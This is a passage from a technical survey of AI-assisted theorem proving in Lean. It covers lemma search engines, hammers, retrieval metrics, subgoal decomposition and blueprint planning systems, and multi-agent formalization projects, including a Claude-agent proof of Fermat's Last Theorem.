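An English query resembles an English description more than it resembles Lean code, so these engines usually add descriptions to the library. LeanSearch, for example, lists each formal lemma with an informal name and a sentence explaining it. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the Lean community officially supports LeanSearch and that Mathlib includes a client for it. LeanExplore, Moogle and Lean Finder offer similar searches. In h1, LeanExplore returns six results per query, each with its name, module, formal signature and description.

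A theorem's description still differs from what someone searching for it would type. *Lean Finder* (Lu, Emond and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a search engine built around the questions mathematicians ask. They report a relative improvement of over 30% on earlier engines and GPT-4o in tests with real queries, informal statements and proof states.

### Searching from the proof state

A search can also use the current goal as the query, so the model doesn't have to write one. ReProver, the prover that comes with LeanDojo, retrieves lemmas for each proof state and gives them to the model that writes the next tactic.

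Retrievers of this kind often learn by contrastive training. Each training example pairs a proof state with a lemma that the human proof used there. Training moves the vectors for the state and that lemma closer together and pushes other lemmas' vectors away. The retriever can learn connections that a description wouldn't reveal. The goal in the running example contains no differences, but a retriever trained on many such inequalities could still suggest `sq_nonneg`.

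REAL-Prover also retrieves theorems at every step of a tree search. According to Requena and colleagues, it improved on earlier tree-search provers by over 10% on FATE-M, an easier companion to FATE-X. That comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

Automatic retrieval suits small tactic generators, which may handle thousands of states and often can't write a useful query. A general-purpose model can usually do better by writing its own search queries, because it may need a lemma for a planned step that the current proof state may not mention.

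### Hammers

A hammer goes further and tries to prove the goal with the lemmas it finds. Isabelle's Sledgehammer is the best-known example. A typical hammer works in four steps:

1. It selects lemmas from the library that look relevant to the goal.
2. It translates the goal and the lemmas into a simpler logic that automatic provers can read.
3. It runs one or more automatic provers with a time limit.
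4. If one finds a proof, the hammer uses the lemmas in it to rebuild the proof inside the checker, where the kernel verifies it.

The last step means that nobody has to trust the translation or the automatic prover.

Selection is harder for a hammer than for a tactic generator, which can look for one lemma at a time. If a proof needs four lemmas and the selector independently finds each with probability 0.9, it finds all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Selecting more lemmas improves the odds, but each extra lemma gives the automatic prover more combinations to try.

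*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes how premise selectors have changed. MePo, which Sledgehammer has long used, is symbolic, while MaSh and the selector in CoqHammer use traditional machine learning. The paper's own selector, LeanPremise, uses a language model to compute embeddings, with training data and an objective designed for a hammer. Magnushammer skips the automatic prover and passes its selected lemmas directly to the tactics that rebuild proofs.

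Hammers work well on self-contained goals that follow from a few known facts by routine logic. They work poorly on goals that need a new definition or an unusual induction, since selecting lemmas doesn't supply either. If a prover's language model takes much more compute than a hammer, the prover can try the hammer on each small goal before calling the model.

### Measuring a search engine

The usual measure is recall at k, the share of the relevant lemmas that appear among the first k results, averaged over queries. If a proof uses four lemmas and three of them are in the first ten results, recall at 10 is 75%.

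Many tests have one correct lemma per query, so recall at k is the share of queries with that lemma in the first k results. Suppose a search returns the correct lemma at positions 1, 2, 4 and 9 for four queries and doesn't return it for a fifth. Recall at 1 is 20%, recall at 5 is 60% and recall at 10 is 80%. A prover that receives six results per search, as in h1, would get the correct lemma for three of the five queries.

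*LeanSearch v2* (2026) compares engines on MathlibQR, a test of this kind with 810 queries. Its own engine first uses embeddings to find candidates quickly. A second model, called a reranker, then rates each candidate against the query. Reranking adds about ten percentage points to recall for k up to 10, so it is worth the extra computing time when the prover is given only a few results.

*Lean Finder V2* reports a further 14% relative improvement in recall at 10 on MathlibQR, which would raise a recall of 70%, for example, to about 80%. It also finds that every engine does worse on ambiguous queries than on ones with plenty of context, although the gap for Lean Finder V2 itself is only 2.6 percentage points. "AM-GM inequality" is ambiguous because it could mean the two-variable case, the general case or a weighted version. The model can often avoid this problem by including the lemma's types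 and conclusion in the query.

High recall doesn't guarantee more proofs. Either `sq_nonneg` or `two_mul_le_add_sq` leads to a short proof of the running example, but a test that accepts only one answer per query would count one of them as a miss. *LeanSearch v2* partly addresses this by also having Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the top five results from each engine. Finding out whether search helps a prover still requires running the prover with and without it.

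### Does search help a prover?

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, ran such a test. Their system has a general-purpose model plan the proof and a specialized model prove the parts. The general model writes five search queries for a theorem, gets the five closest results for each, and keeps only the ones it considers relevant. The system searches again if Lean's errors point to missing or incorrect lemma names. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, the results on miniF2F were:

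| Specialized model | Search | Solved | Calls to general model | Tokens from general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | no | 97.1% | 426 | 2.1 million |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | yes | 98.4% | 420 | 1.9 million |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | no | 97.9% | 862 | 4.0 million |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | yes | 99.2% | 548 | 2.3 million |

The calls and tokens are averages over the problems that the system had to split into parts. With either model, search solved only three more of the 244 problems, which could easily be chance. The reduction in work with Goedel-Prover-V2 is more convincing, since search cut calls by over a third and tokens by over 40%. But with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 the number of calls to the general model hardly changed, so the size of the reduction depends on the models.

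The evidence from simpler agents on how much search helps looks contradictory. In AxProverBase, search was the least useful of the three main components, after feedback and memory. In h1, removing the search tools, the REPL and the language server together cut the number of problems solved from 69 to 49 on Putnam and from 63 to 49 on FATE-X.

Moalla and colleagues attribute the difference to how many turns the model has to act on what it finds. In AxProverBase, the model sends all its searches in one batch, so no query can build on the result of another. It then has to write a complete proof without first testing the lemmas it found. In h1, the model can find `two_mul_le_add_sq`, look up its exact statement, try it in a scratch file and search again if it doesn't fit, all before it changes the proof.

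Their experiment varying the number of turns between reflections supports this. With only one turn, h1 did no better overall with every tool than without the extra tools. However, a one-turn limit interrupts editing and repair as well as search, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from search.

The two studies also differ in other ways. Requena and colleagues tested search with Claude Opus 4.5, while Moalla and colleagues used Gemini models, which may have memorized Mathlib less accurately. Requena and colleagues also added search last, after feedback and memory had fixed many of the errors that search might have prevented. A cleaner test would keep the model the same and give AxProverBase several rounds of searches before each proof.

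The drop in h1 also makes search itself look more valuable than it is. Adding back any one search tool, or just the REPL, recovered most of the loss, and removing any one tool from the full set reduced the number of problems solved by at most four. It makes sense that the REPL can stand in for a search engine, since a model can use it to check a guessed name with `#check` or to run `exact?`, a tactic that looks for a library lemma that closes the goal. A builder therefore needs some way to look up lemmas and test them, but probably gains little from a third or fourth search engine.

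Models differ widely in how much they search. Yao gave six models a tool that combines Lean Finder and Loogle, and had them write and verify programs for 423 specifications. Over the first ten turns, GPT-5.4 made 5.3 searches for every proof it submitted and solved 60.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 0.28 searches per submission and solved 14.2%. But GPT-5.4-mini made 7.2 searches per submission and solved only 36.6%, so we can't conclude that more searching caused GPT-5.4's better result. Yao suggests that the tasks were harder for the smaller model, so it needed more lookups before each attempt.

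### When search goes wrong

Many search results look relevant but don't help. LeanSearch lists the lemma `pow_add_pow_le'` as "Sum of Powers Inequality with Factor Two". With exponent 2, it gives a² + b² ≤ 2(a + b)² for nonnegative a and b. A query about the running example might well return this lemma, since it involves sums of squares and a factor of two. But the lemma gives an upper bound on the sum of squares, and the proof needs a lower bound.

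A lemma can also state the right inequality for the wrong type. `ENNReal.two_mul_le_add_sq`, in Verified-zkEVM's *ToMathlib.Data.ENNReal.SumSquares*, has the same formula as the Mathlib lemma but applies to the nonnegative real numbers together with infinity. Lean would therefore reject it in the running example, where a, b and c can be negative.

Sometimes a search result is useful but needs another step. In *help plsssss amgm*, Annie Yuan (2024) asked on a Lean forum how to prove that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab). Floris van Doorn pointed to `two_mul_le_add_sq` but warned that its form wasn't quite right. To use the lemma, one has to apply it to √a and √b and then simplify the squares. The question also had a problem that no search would have fixed. Yuan had written the square root as `(a * b) ^ (1/2)`, and Lean by default reads that exponent as a division of natural numbers, which gives 0.

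Long lists of results take up context that the model needs for its proof, and the model might try the irrelevant lemmas in them. Varambally and colleagues' system can retrieve 25 results for a theorem, so the general model filters them before it plans the proof. In h1, each search returns at most six results, and most tool replies are limited to 6,000 characters.

A search index built from a different version of Mathlib than the installed one may return a lemma that doesn't exist yet in the installed version, or one that has since been renamed. The model then gets an "unknown identifier" error for a name it copied correctly, and may then treat the search tool as unreliable. *LeanSearch v2* compared four engines that covered different versions of Mathlib, so it used only the 171 declarations they had in common. Text search over the installed source files avoids the version mismatch. For other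 engines, the harness can run `#check` on each result in the prover's environment and drop the names that fail. A Mathlib index also leaves out a project's own definitions, which the model has to look up in the project's files.

A model may search for the whole theorem instead of the lemmas it needs. In their prompt, Moalla and colleagues warn the model not to invent a name for the finished result, such as the problem's name followed by `_true`, in the hope that a proof already exists. They instruct it to look for supporting lemmas and prove the target itself.

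## Splitting a proof into subgoals

Library search only finds lemmas that someone has already proved. A hard theorem usually also needs intermediate results of its own, and a prover can state these first and work on each separately.

### From a plan to a finished proof

Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A general-purpose model writes a proof plan in ordinary language.
2. The model turns the plan into a skeleton, a Lean proof that states the intermediate claims, leaves `sorry` in place of their proofs and derives the theorem from them.
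3. Lean compiles the skeleton, and the model corrects any errors.
4. The harness turns each `sorry` into a separate theorem with the variables and hypotheses it needs.
5. A prover works on these theorems, often in parallel, using repair, tactic search or any other method.
6. The harness puts the finished proofs back into the skeleton, and Lean checks the whole file.

For the running example, the plan could be the earlier proof from the two-variable inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y². The skeleton looks like this:

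```lean
theorem products_le_squares (a b c : ℝ) :
    a * b + b * c + c * a ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 := by
  have hab : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  have hbc : 2 * b * c ≤ b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 := by sorry
  have hca : 2 * c * a ≤ c ^ 2 + a ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` states a claim that later lines can use. The final `linarith` adds the three claims and halves the sum, and Lean accepts the file. The theorem now follows from the three claims, however the prover ends up proving them. As a separate theorem, the first claim needs only one line of proof:

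```lean
theorem sub_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Extraction is easy here because the claims need no hypotheses. In a longer proof, a claim can depend on anything stated above it, and the separate theorem has to list every hypothesis it uses. If the harness drops a hypothesis, the separate theorem may be false even though the original claim was true.

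*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses the cautious solution of adding all the earlier claims as hypotheses of each later one. In the running example, the theorem for b and c would get the inequality for a and b as a hypothesis it doesn't need.

Varambally and colleagues instead have the general model write the separate theorems, so it can leave out irrelevant hypotheses. They found this more reliable than parsing the source code or reading the goals from Lean's internal data. Their system, Hilbert, counts the `have` statements to make sure the model hasn't skipped any. It then compiles the new theorems together with a version of the skeleton that calls them, before trying to prove them.

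Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection*, automate the step completely. Their system, Delta Prover, has its own small language on top of Lean for writing skeletons. It records every subgoal and its dependencies, so the software can extract the subgoals and later assemble the full proof without a model. But no model has seen this language in training, so the prompt has to include examples of it. Pantograph and AXLE, described in the section on connecting the checker, extract subgoals from ordinary Lean files and are probably easier to start with.

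### Why splitting saves work

Suppose a proof consists of five independent lemmas, each a fifth of the work, and the model proves each of them half the time. A whole-proof try has to get all five right at once, so it succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. Eight such tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 1/32)⁸ ≈ 22%.

Eight tries at each lemma take the same amount of work. They prove any one lemma with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, and all five with probability

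(1 − 0.5⁸)⁵ ≈ 98%.

This is the same formula as for tactic search, with lemmas in place of tactics. The actual compute is even lower, because the prover can stop working on a lemma once it has a proof. Each lemma takes about two tries on average, so the five lemmas together take about as much compute as two whole proofs.

The calculation leaves out the work of finding the split, which takes model calls and may fail. It also assumes that all five lemmas are true. If one is false, the prover will never complete the proof.

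It also assumes that repeated tries at a lemma are independent. At the opposite extreme, the model would always prove half of these lemmas and never prove the rest. It could then prove only 1 in 32 of these theorems, and extra tries wouldn't help with either method. Real lemmas fall somewhere in between, so after enough failures, trying a different split is a better use of the budget than retrying the same lemma.

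### Skeletons that compile but lead nowhere

Here is another split of the running example:

```lean
  have hab : a * b ≤ a ^ 2 := by sorry
  have hbc : b * c ≤ b ^ 2 := by sorry
  have hca : c * a ≤ c ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Lean accepts this skeleton too, because the three claims add up to the theorem. But they are the same three goals that the term-by-term step left, and the first is false for a = 1 and b = 2. Compiling a skeleton only tests whether the claims imply the theorem, so a skeleton can compile even when some of its claims are false.

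Since the first claim is now a theorem of its own, the prover can try to disprove it:

```lean
theorem hab_false : ¬ ∀ a b : ℝ, a * b ≤ a ^ 2 := by
  intro h
  have h12 := h 1 2
  norm_num at h12
```

The prover has to negate the whole statement, including the quantifier `∀` ("for all"). For unspecified a and b, it can prove neither a·b ≤ a² nor its negation, since the inequality is true for some numbers and false for others.

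A disproof shows that the plan has to change, but not how. Sometimes adding a hypothesis is enough. For positive numbers, a·b ≤ a² holds exactly when b ≤ a, so adding b ≤ a as a hypothesis would repair that claim. But the other two claims require c ≤ b and a ≤ c, and all three conditions hold only if the numbers are equal. Extra hypotheses therefore can't repair this split, and the model needs a new plan.

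A split can also be useless without containing anything false. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. The prover unfolded the definitions in a goal to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back up to get a subgoal identical to the original goal. Lean accepted every step, and the prover repeated the cycle until its budget ran out.

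To prevent this, LEAP has a language model review each split before adding it to the plan. The reviewer judges whether the subgoals are relevant, easier than the original goal and likely to lead to a proof. LEAP needed two runs to solve A5 with the reviewer, and failed in all eight runs without it. This is only one problem, but the reviewer uses little compute compared with a wasted run. A text comparison would catch a subgoal identical to the original goal, but not one that restates it in a different form.

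### The first systems: one skeleton at a time

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the sequence of informal proof, formal skeleton and automated proof. It used Isabelle, which had the strongest automation for filling in small steps. The informal proof came from a person or from Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text. Codex, OpenAI's model for code, turned it into a skeleton. Sledgehammer and 11 standard tactics then tried to fill the gaps.

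This automation alone solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. It solved 39.3% with skeletons based on human proofs and 38.9% with skeletons based on proofs from the largest Minerva model. Removing the informal proofs lowered the score to 34.0%, and removing the automation lowered it to 30.3%. If Sledgehammer couldn't fill a gap, the system discarded the whole skeleton. It could write up to 100 skeletons per problem, but it didn't use the failed ones to improve later ones.

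DeepSeek-Prover-V2 brought the method to Lean and replaced the automation with a language model. The general model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the plan and the skeleton, and a much smaller 7-billion-parameter prover tried to prove the subgoals. Together they solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems.

Ren and colleagues used this system mainly to produce training data. They looked for problems that the small prover couldn't solve whole, but for which it could prove every subgoal. For each one, they joined DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to the assembled proof. They then trained a single large model to plan and prove in one pass, first on a few hundred of these examples and then with reinforcement learning. Early in that training, the model's proofs often didn't follow its plan. Penalizing proofs that left out planned claims made the model more accurate, especially on complex theorems.

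### Collecting lemmas without a plan

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) states each intermediate result as a separate `lemma` before the theorem, instead of as a `have` inside the proof. Lean can then check each lemma by itself, and an error in one doesn't affect the others. The system keeps all the lemmas in a pool, with their proofs, difficulty and dependencies on each other, so a lemma from one attempt can help another.

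On the hardest problems, the system starts without a plan and generates about 5,000 conjectures, such as that an unknown function is injective or periodic. It tries to prove or disprove each one, adds the proved ones to a pool and uses them to generate more conjectures. After several days, the pool contains thousands of facts. The system ranks them and gives a few hundred to the model for its attempts at the main theorem.

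The ranking favours lemmas that the prover rarely managed to prove, because these often turned out to be crucial. Keeping a lemma saves little work if the prover can easily prove it again. The ranking also uses a language model's judgement of relevance, and the system drops lemmas with very short proofs.

Seed-Prover solved problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. It solved five of the six problems overall, one of them with a separate geometry engine. The method suits problems for which the model can't produce an initial plan. Most of the conjectures never appear in the final proof, so starting this way takes too much compute when the model can already write a reasonable plan.

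*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Seed-Prover's successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, as combining skeletons with repeated refinement. The paper gives its PutnamBench score as 87.9%, up from 50.4% for the first version.

### When a subgoal is still too hard

A prover that can't prove a subgoal can write a new skeleton or split the subgoal again. Delta Prover first tries to prove the whole theorem with a repair loop and splits it only if that fails. It then runs a repair loop on each subgoal. If any subgoals remain unsolved, the model receives a list of them and writes a revised skeleton.

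Zhou and colleagues tested splitting on a 2019 olympiad problem about functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Repair alone had failed after 1,024 model calls. Delta Prover split the problem into 83 subgoals and solved each in four calls on average, about 332 in total. They chose the problem because earlier provers had failed on it, so the result doesn't show how much splitting helps in general. On miniF2F as a whole, Delta Prover solved 95.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while 16,384 independent attempts by the same model solved 49.1%. That difference includes the effect of repair as well as splitting.

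Hilbert splits difficult subgoals again. For each subgoal, it goes through these steps until one succeeds:

1. A specialized prover makes four attempts.
2. The general model judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated. If it isn't, the system returns to the skeleton with this feedback.
3. The general model tries to write a short proof and repairs it with Lean's feedback. It gives up on incorrect proofs longer than 30 lines.
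4. The system splits the subgoal into smaller ones and treats each of them in the same way, down to a maximum depth of five.

The specialized prover runs first because it takes little compute and a proof shows that the subgoal is true. The general model's check then catches missing hypotheses and unexpected behavior in Lean's definitions. For example, natural-number subtraction in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

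Varambally and colleagues solved 75% of miniF2F with the specialized prover alone. Two levels of splitting raised this to 98.4%. Some of the gain came from the general model's own short proofs. When they turned that step off, the score still rose with depth, but more slowly.

Splitting helped far less when the planner, the general model that writes the proof skeletons, was weak. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, it solved 88, about as many as the specialized prover had solved with self-correction and no planner. On the easier miniF2F problems, using gpt-oss-120b still raised the score to 90.8%. A builder with a limited budget should probably pay for a better planner before a better prover.

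### Sharing lemmas between branches

Repeated splitting produces a tree in which every subgoal belongs to one parent. In the good split of the running example, the three claims are the same inequality with different letters, but a prover that treats them as separate branches will prove it three times. The waste is small here, but in a large tree the same difficult lemma may appear in several branches, each of which has its own failed attempts and further splits.

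LEAP stores its subgoals in a graph instead of a tree, with goals as OR nodes and splits as AND nodes, much as in tactic search. Several splits can use the same lemma, which then has to be proved only once. The model can also propose lemmas that the current split doesn't need but a later one might. Before adding a split, the harness checks that it doesn't create a cycle, because then a lemma could be used in its own proof.

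Kung and colleagues measured the benefit by turning off the sharing and leaving the rest of the system the same. They used Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 olympiad-style problems:

| Version of LEAP | Basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, no shared lemmas | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Graph with shared lemmas | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

With two runs per problem, a difference of eight problems isn't strong evidence, but sharing helped more on the advanced set, which would make sense if harder proofs have more subgoals in common. Hilbert with the same general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 11 of the 30 basic problems and 2 of the 30 advanced ones. Even the tree version of LEAP did far better, so LEAP's advantage over Hilbert mostly comes from something other than the graph.

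LEAP can also handle much longer proofs. It formalized part of the solution to a problem posed by Donald Knuth, on splitting a certain graph into three cycles that each visit every vertex. The informal proof of this part is about 20 pages long, and the Lean proof is over 5,000 lines. The model was given the informal proof, so its task was to divide up a known argument.

### Rewriting the whole plan

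LEAP doesn't restructure a split once it is in the graph. The prover can work on the split's lemmas or try an alternative split, but it doesn't reorganize the whole plan. This can be a problem if lemmas in several branches rest on the same bad definition, so some newer provers let the model rewrite the entire plan after each round of failures.

The idea of a blueprint comes from large human projects. A blueprint is a dependency graph of the definitions and lemmas that lead to a target theorem. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a tool by Patrick Massot that helps people divide the work of formalizing a long proof. The paper's own tool reads the dependencies directly from the Lean code, and the resulting graph can reveal errors that compiling doesn't. For example, in a project on prime numbers, Terence Tao noticed that an AI-written proof of one lemma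 used none of the lemmas around it, and the lemma turned out to be misstated.

*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) keeps the plan as a list of statements in order of dependency. One agent can edit the plan, and another writes Lean code for a single statement. A third can't edit anything and answers one yes-or-no question at a time. If the Lean code for a statement still has gaps, the third agent judges whether the statement is true and, if so, whether to split it. If the code compiles without gaps, the third agent checks whether it proves the statement in the plan.

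One example is a theorem of Burnside about groups of permutations of a set with a prime number of elements. The first plan had six statements. The Lean code for one of them compiled but proved something weaker than planned, so the planner restored the full statement and added a helper lemma. Another lemma was false as written because it lacked a hypothesis. Others were true but too hard, so the planner split them. The plan grew to 12 statements, then 21, then 32 before the prover completed the theorem.

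A growing plan isn't always a sign of progress. In eight runs on the Banach–Stone theorem, MerLean-Prover's plans had 16 statements on average and the runs took just under four hours. In a separate trial run, the plan reached 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours. Li, Zhu and Ren suspect that the planner had chosen an approach with little support in Mathlib.

Goedel-Architect, from Chung and colleagues, goes further and revises the plan as a whole. The model writes the complete blueprint as one Lean file. In place of each missing proof, it lists the lemmas and definitions that the proof may use. The harness rejects the file if the dependencies form a cycle, the target theorem has changed, or a lemma contributes nothing to the theorem's proof. A separate prover then works on the lemmas in parallel, and for each one it is given only the lemma and its listed dependencies.

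After each round, the model gets the results for the whole graph and writes a new version of it. It can add lemmas, correct statements, change dependencies or remove a branch. A finished proof carries over as long as its lemma's statement and dependencies stay the same. For the running example, a good blueprint would contain a single lemma stating that 2xy ≤ x² + y² for all x and y, and a theorem that uses the lemma three times.

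Chung and colleagues compared the graph with a recursion tree by running Hilbert's algorithm with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model they used for Goedel-Architect. Hilbert solved 83.6% of miniF2F, or 84.4% with Goedel-Architect's lemma prover, while Goedel-Architect solved 99.2%. The lemma prover therefore explains little of the difference. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because the two systems also have different prompts and give the planner different feedback. Hilbert also did worse than a plain tool-using agent given the same model and 32 attempts, so its design may not suit this model.

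The blueprint still depends on a sound overall argument. Goedel-Architect failed every run on nine olympiad and Putnam problems, with 4 to 12 runs per problem. It solved all nine when the first blueprint was based on an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini may be better at mathematics than the DeepSeek model, so the gain may come from better ideas as much as from having a proof in words. Either way, the prover could formalize the arguments but hadn't found them.

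These are the main results on the common benchmarks:

| System | miniF2F test | PutnamBench | Putnam 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove (Isabelle) | 39.3% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 | – |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 331 of 657 | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | – | 87.9% | 11 of 12 |
| Delta Prover | 95.9% | – | – |
| Hilbert | 99.2% | 462 of 660 | 4 of 12 |
| LEAP | – | – | 12 of 12 |
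| MerLean-Prover | – | – | 12 of 12 |
| Goedel-Architect | 99.2% | 508 of 672 | 7 of 12 |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs | 100% | 597 of 672 | 11 of 12 |

MerLean-Prover also solved 10 of the 23 FormalQualBench theorems, nine of them within the official four hours. The systems use different models and budgets, so we can't tell from the table which way of splitting is best. The results also don't show that a separate planning stage is necessary, since h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems without one, using the same DeepSeek model as Goedel-Architect.

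### Learning from failed subgoals

The quality of a revised plan depends on how much the planner learns about the failures. The simplest feedback is a list of the lemmas that have been proved. *Aristotle* describes a version of this in which the model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones. The prompt has the model consider whether the strategy is wrong or the steps are too large for the search.

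Zhu and colleagues found that such a list isn't always enough. GPT-5 Pro wrote a blueprint for a multivariable version of Taylor's theorem, and Aristotle tried to prove the lemmas. After GPT-5 Pro refined the parts that remained, Aristotle proved all but three. The remaining failures occurred because the blueprint used Lean's ordinary derivative for a function on an interval, where it needed the derivative within that interval. This made some of the lemmas false. GPT-5 Pro hadn't corrected the mistake, so the researchers fixed it by hand. They suggest giving the planner counterexamples or a structured account of each failure.

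If Goedel-Architect's prover finds that a lemma is false, it can submit a proof of the negation, which Lean checks. The planner then receives the disproof, an explanation of the counterexample, and a suggested correction. This happened on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, with one to four false lemmas each, so false lemmas are a normal part of planning even for a system that solves most of the benchmark.

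One example is Problem A6 from the 1971 Putnam competition, which is to show that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a nonnegative integer. The blueprint contained a lemma stating that if an integer-valued function f never decreases and satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n), then f is a power function, f(n) = nᵏ.

The prover disproved this with the function that is 0 everywhere, which satisfies both conditions but is not a power function, since a power function equals 1 at n = 1. According to the explanation, the multiplication rule only gives f(1) = f(1)², so f(1) can be 0 or 1. The next blueprint added the hypothesis f(1) = 1, following a suggestion in the explanation. The function in the problem already meets this condition, since 1ᶜ = 1, so the lemma needed only a small correction, unlike the false claims in the running example.

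More often, the prover runs out of budget without proving or disproving a lemma. It must then diagnose the problem as a wrong statement or a proof that is too hard, describe what it tried and where it got stuck, and propose a correction or a further split.

In the blueprint for problem B1 from 1985, one lemma concerned polynomials of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots. It stated that such a polynomial must have at least three nonzero coefficients. The prover used up its budget on small algebraic manipulations, but its diagnosis contained the right argument. A polynomial with fewer nonzero coefficients would be X⁵ or X⁵ + aXᵏ, and none of the possible cases has five distinct integer roots:

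- X⁵ has only the root 0.
- If k is 2 or more, 0 is a repeated root.
- If k = 0, X⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- If k = 1, the polynomial is X(X⁴ + a), which has at most three integer roots.

The prover proposed a separate lemma for each case, and the planner adopted the list almost word for word. In the next round, the prover proved all the new lemmas, which solved the problem.

A disproof is more reliable than a diagnosis because Lean has checked it. The prover may label a false lemma as too hard, and the planner will then split it into smaller lemmas. If those lemmas imply the original, at least one of them must also be false. The mistake adds another round, but the new false lemma is often simpler, so the prover has a better chance of finding a counterexample.

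## Working across a whole project

Most of the provers described so far work on one theorem at a time, each stated in terms of Mathlib. In a larger project, a theorem also depends on definitions and lemmas in the project's own files, and other agents may be changing those files while the prover works.

### Definitions the model has never seen

Suppose a project gives the right-hand side of the running example a name:

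```lean
def squares (a b c : ℝ) : ℝ := a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2
```

Another file then states the theorem as `a * b + b * c + c * a ≤ squares a b c`. The `nlinarith` call that proved the original theorem now fails, because the tactic doesn't unfold definitions and treats `squares a b c` as an unknown quantity. Adding `unfold squares` before the call replaces the name with its formula, and the old proof works again. But the model has to read the file that defines `squares` to know this, since the definition is part of this project and not Mathlib.

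Research papers often need concepts that no library contains. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that writes the missing definitions before it states the main theorem. For each new concept, one agent lists well-known facts about it. Several others write competing definitions and try to prove those facts. Theo then picks a definition based on the share of facts proved, how well the definition matches the paper, and its length.

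The facts work like unit tests in programming. For `squares`, one fact could be that the value is never negative. If an agent typed a minus sign instead of a plus, no prover could prove this fact, and the mistake would show up before anything else depended on the definition.

Theo normally adds the results a paper cites from earlier work as axioms, each linked to its citation, and does not prove them. The team formalized the main theorems of seven research papers with Theo, and only two of the proofs needed no extra axioms.

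### Separating statements from proofs

When a file changes, Lean normally recompiles every file that imports it, even if only the inside of a proof is different. Agents that edit the same files also get in each other's way. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, address both problems with a platform that stores each statement separately from its proofs:

1. An agent posts a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Nobody can change the statement afterwards.
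2. To prove it, an agent submits a separate file with a theorem of exactly the same type. It can also submit a disproof.
3. The proof can import other posted theorems, including ones that nobody has proved yet.
4. Once all the imported theorems have proofs, the platform marks the theorem that uses them as proved.

In the running example, one agent could post 2xy ≤ x² + y² as an open theorem and derive the main inequality from it. Another agent could then prove the lemma without downloading or compiling the main theorem. This extends the skeleton method from the previous section to many files and agents.

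The platform checks each proof only against the statements it imports, so two theorems whose proofs import each other would both pass even though neither is proved. A final check therefore has to confirm that there are no cycles and that no chain of dependencies ends in `sorry`.

In the largest of four projects that Chen and colleagues report, six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines of Lean on two subscriptions costing $200 a month each. An earlier project by another group produced 130,000 lines for a combinatorics textbook in a week, using 30,000 agents at an estimated cost of $100,000. The difference in cost isn't a fair measure of the platform, because the newer project also had stronger models, different mathematics and flat-rate pricing.

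### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Prove2Me to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They followed a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof and took eleven days, not counting several earlier attempts. According to Anthropic, those attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate.

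People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. They wrote no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. But the agents had a lot of earlier human work, including Mathlib, 106 files adapted from two other formalization projects, and one project's blueprint for the opening steps.

In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, but another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. On day 9, the agents caught a false statement at about 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54 p.m.

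The agents were much worse at estimating time. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. They had also estimated weeks for another step, which took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. A harness probably shouldn't abandon a lemma just because an agent expects it to take too long.

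The final theorem depends on 29,511 others, in about 13 million lines of Lean. The run used roughly six billion output tokens. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, the team recompiled every proof from source and then built everything as one Lean project. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

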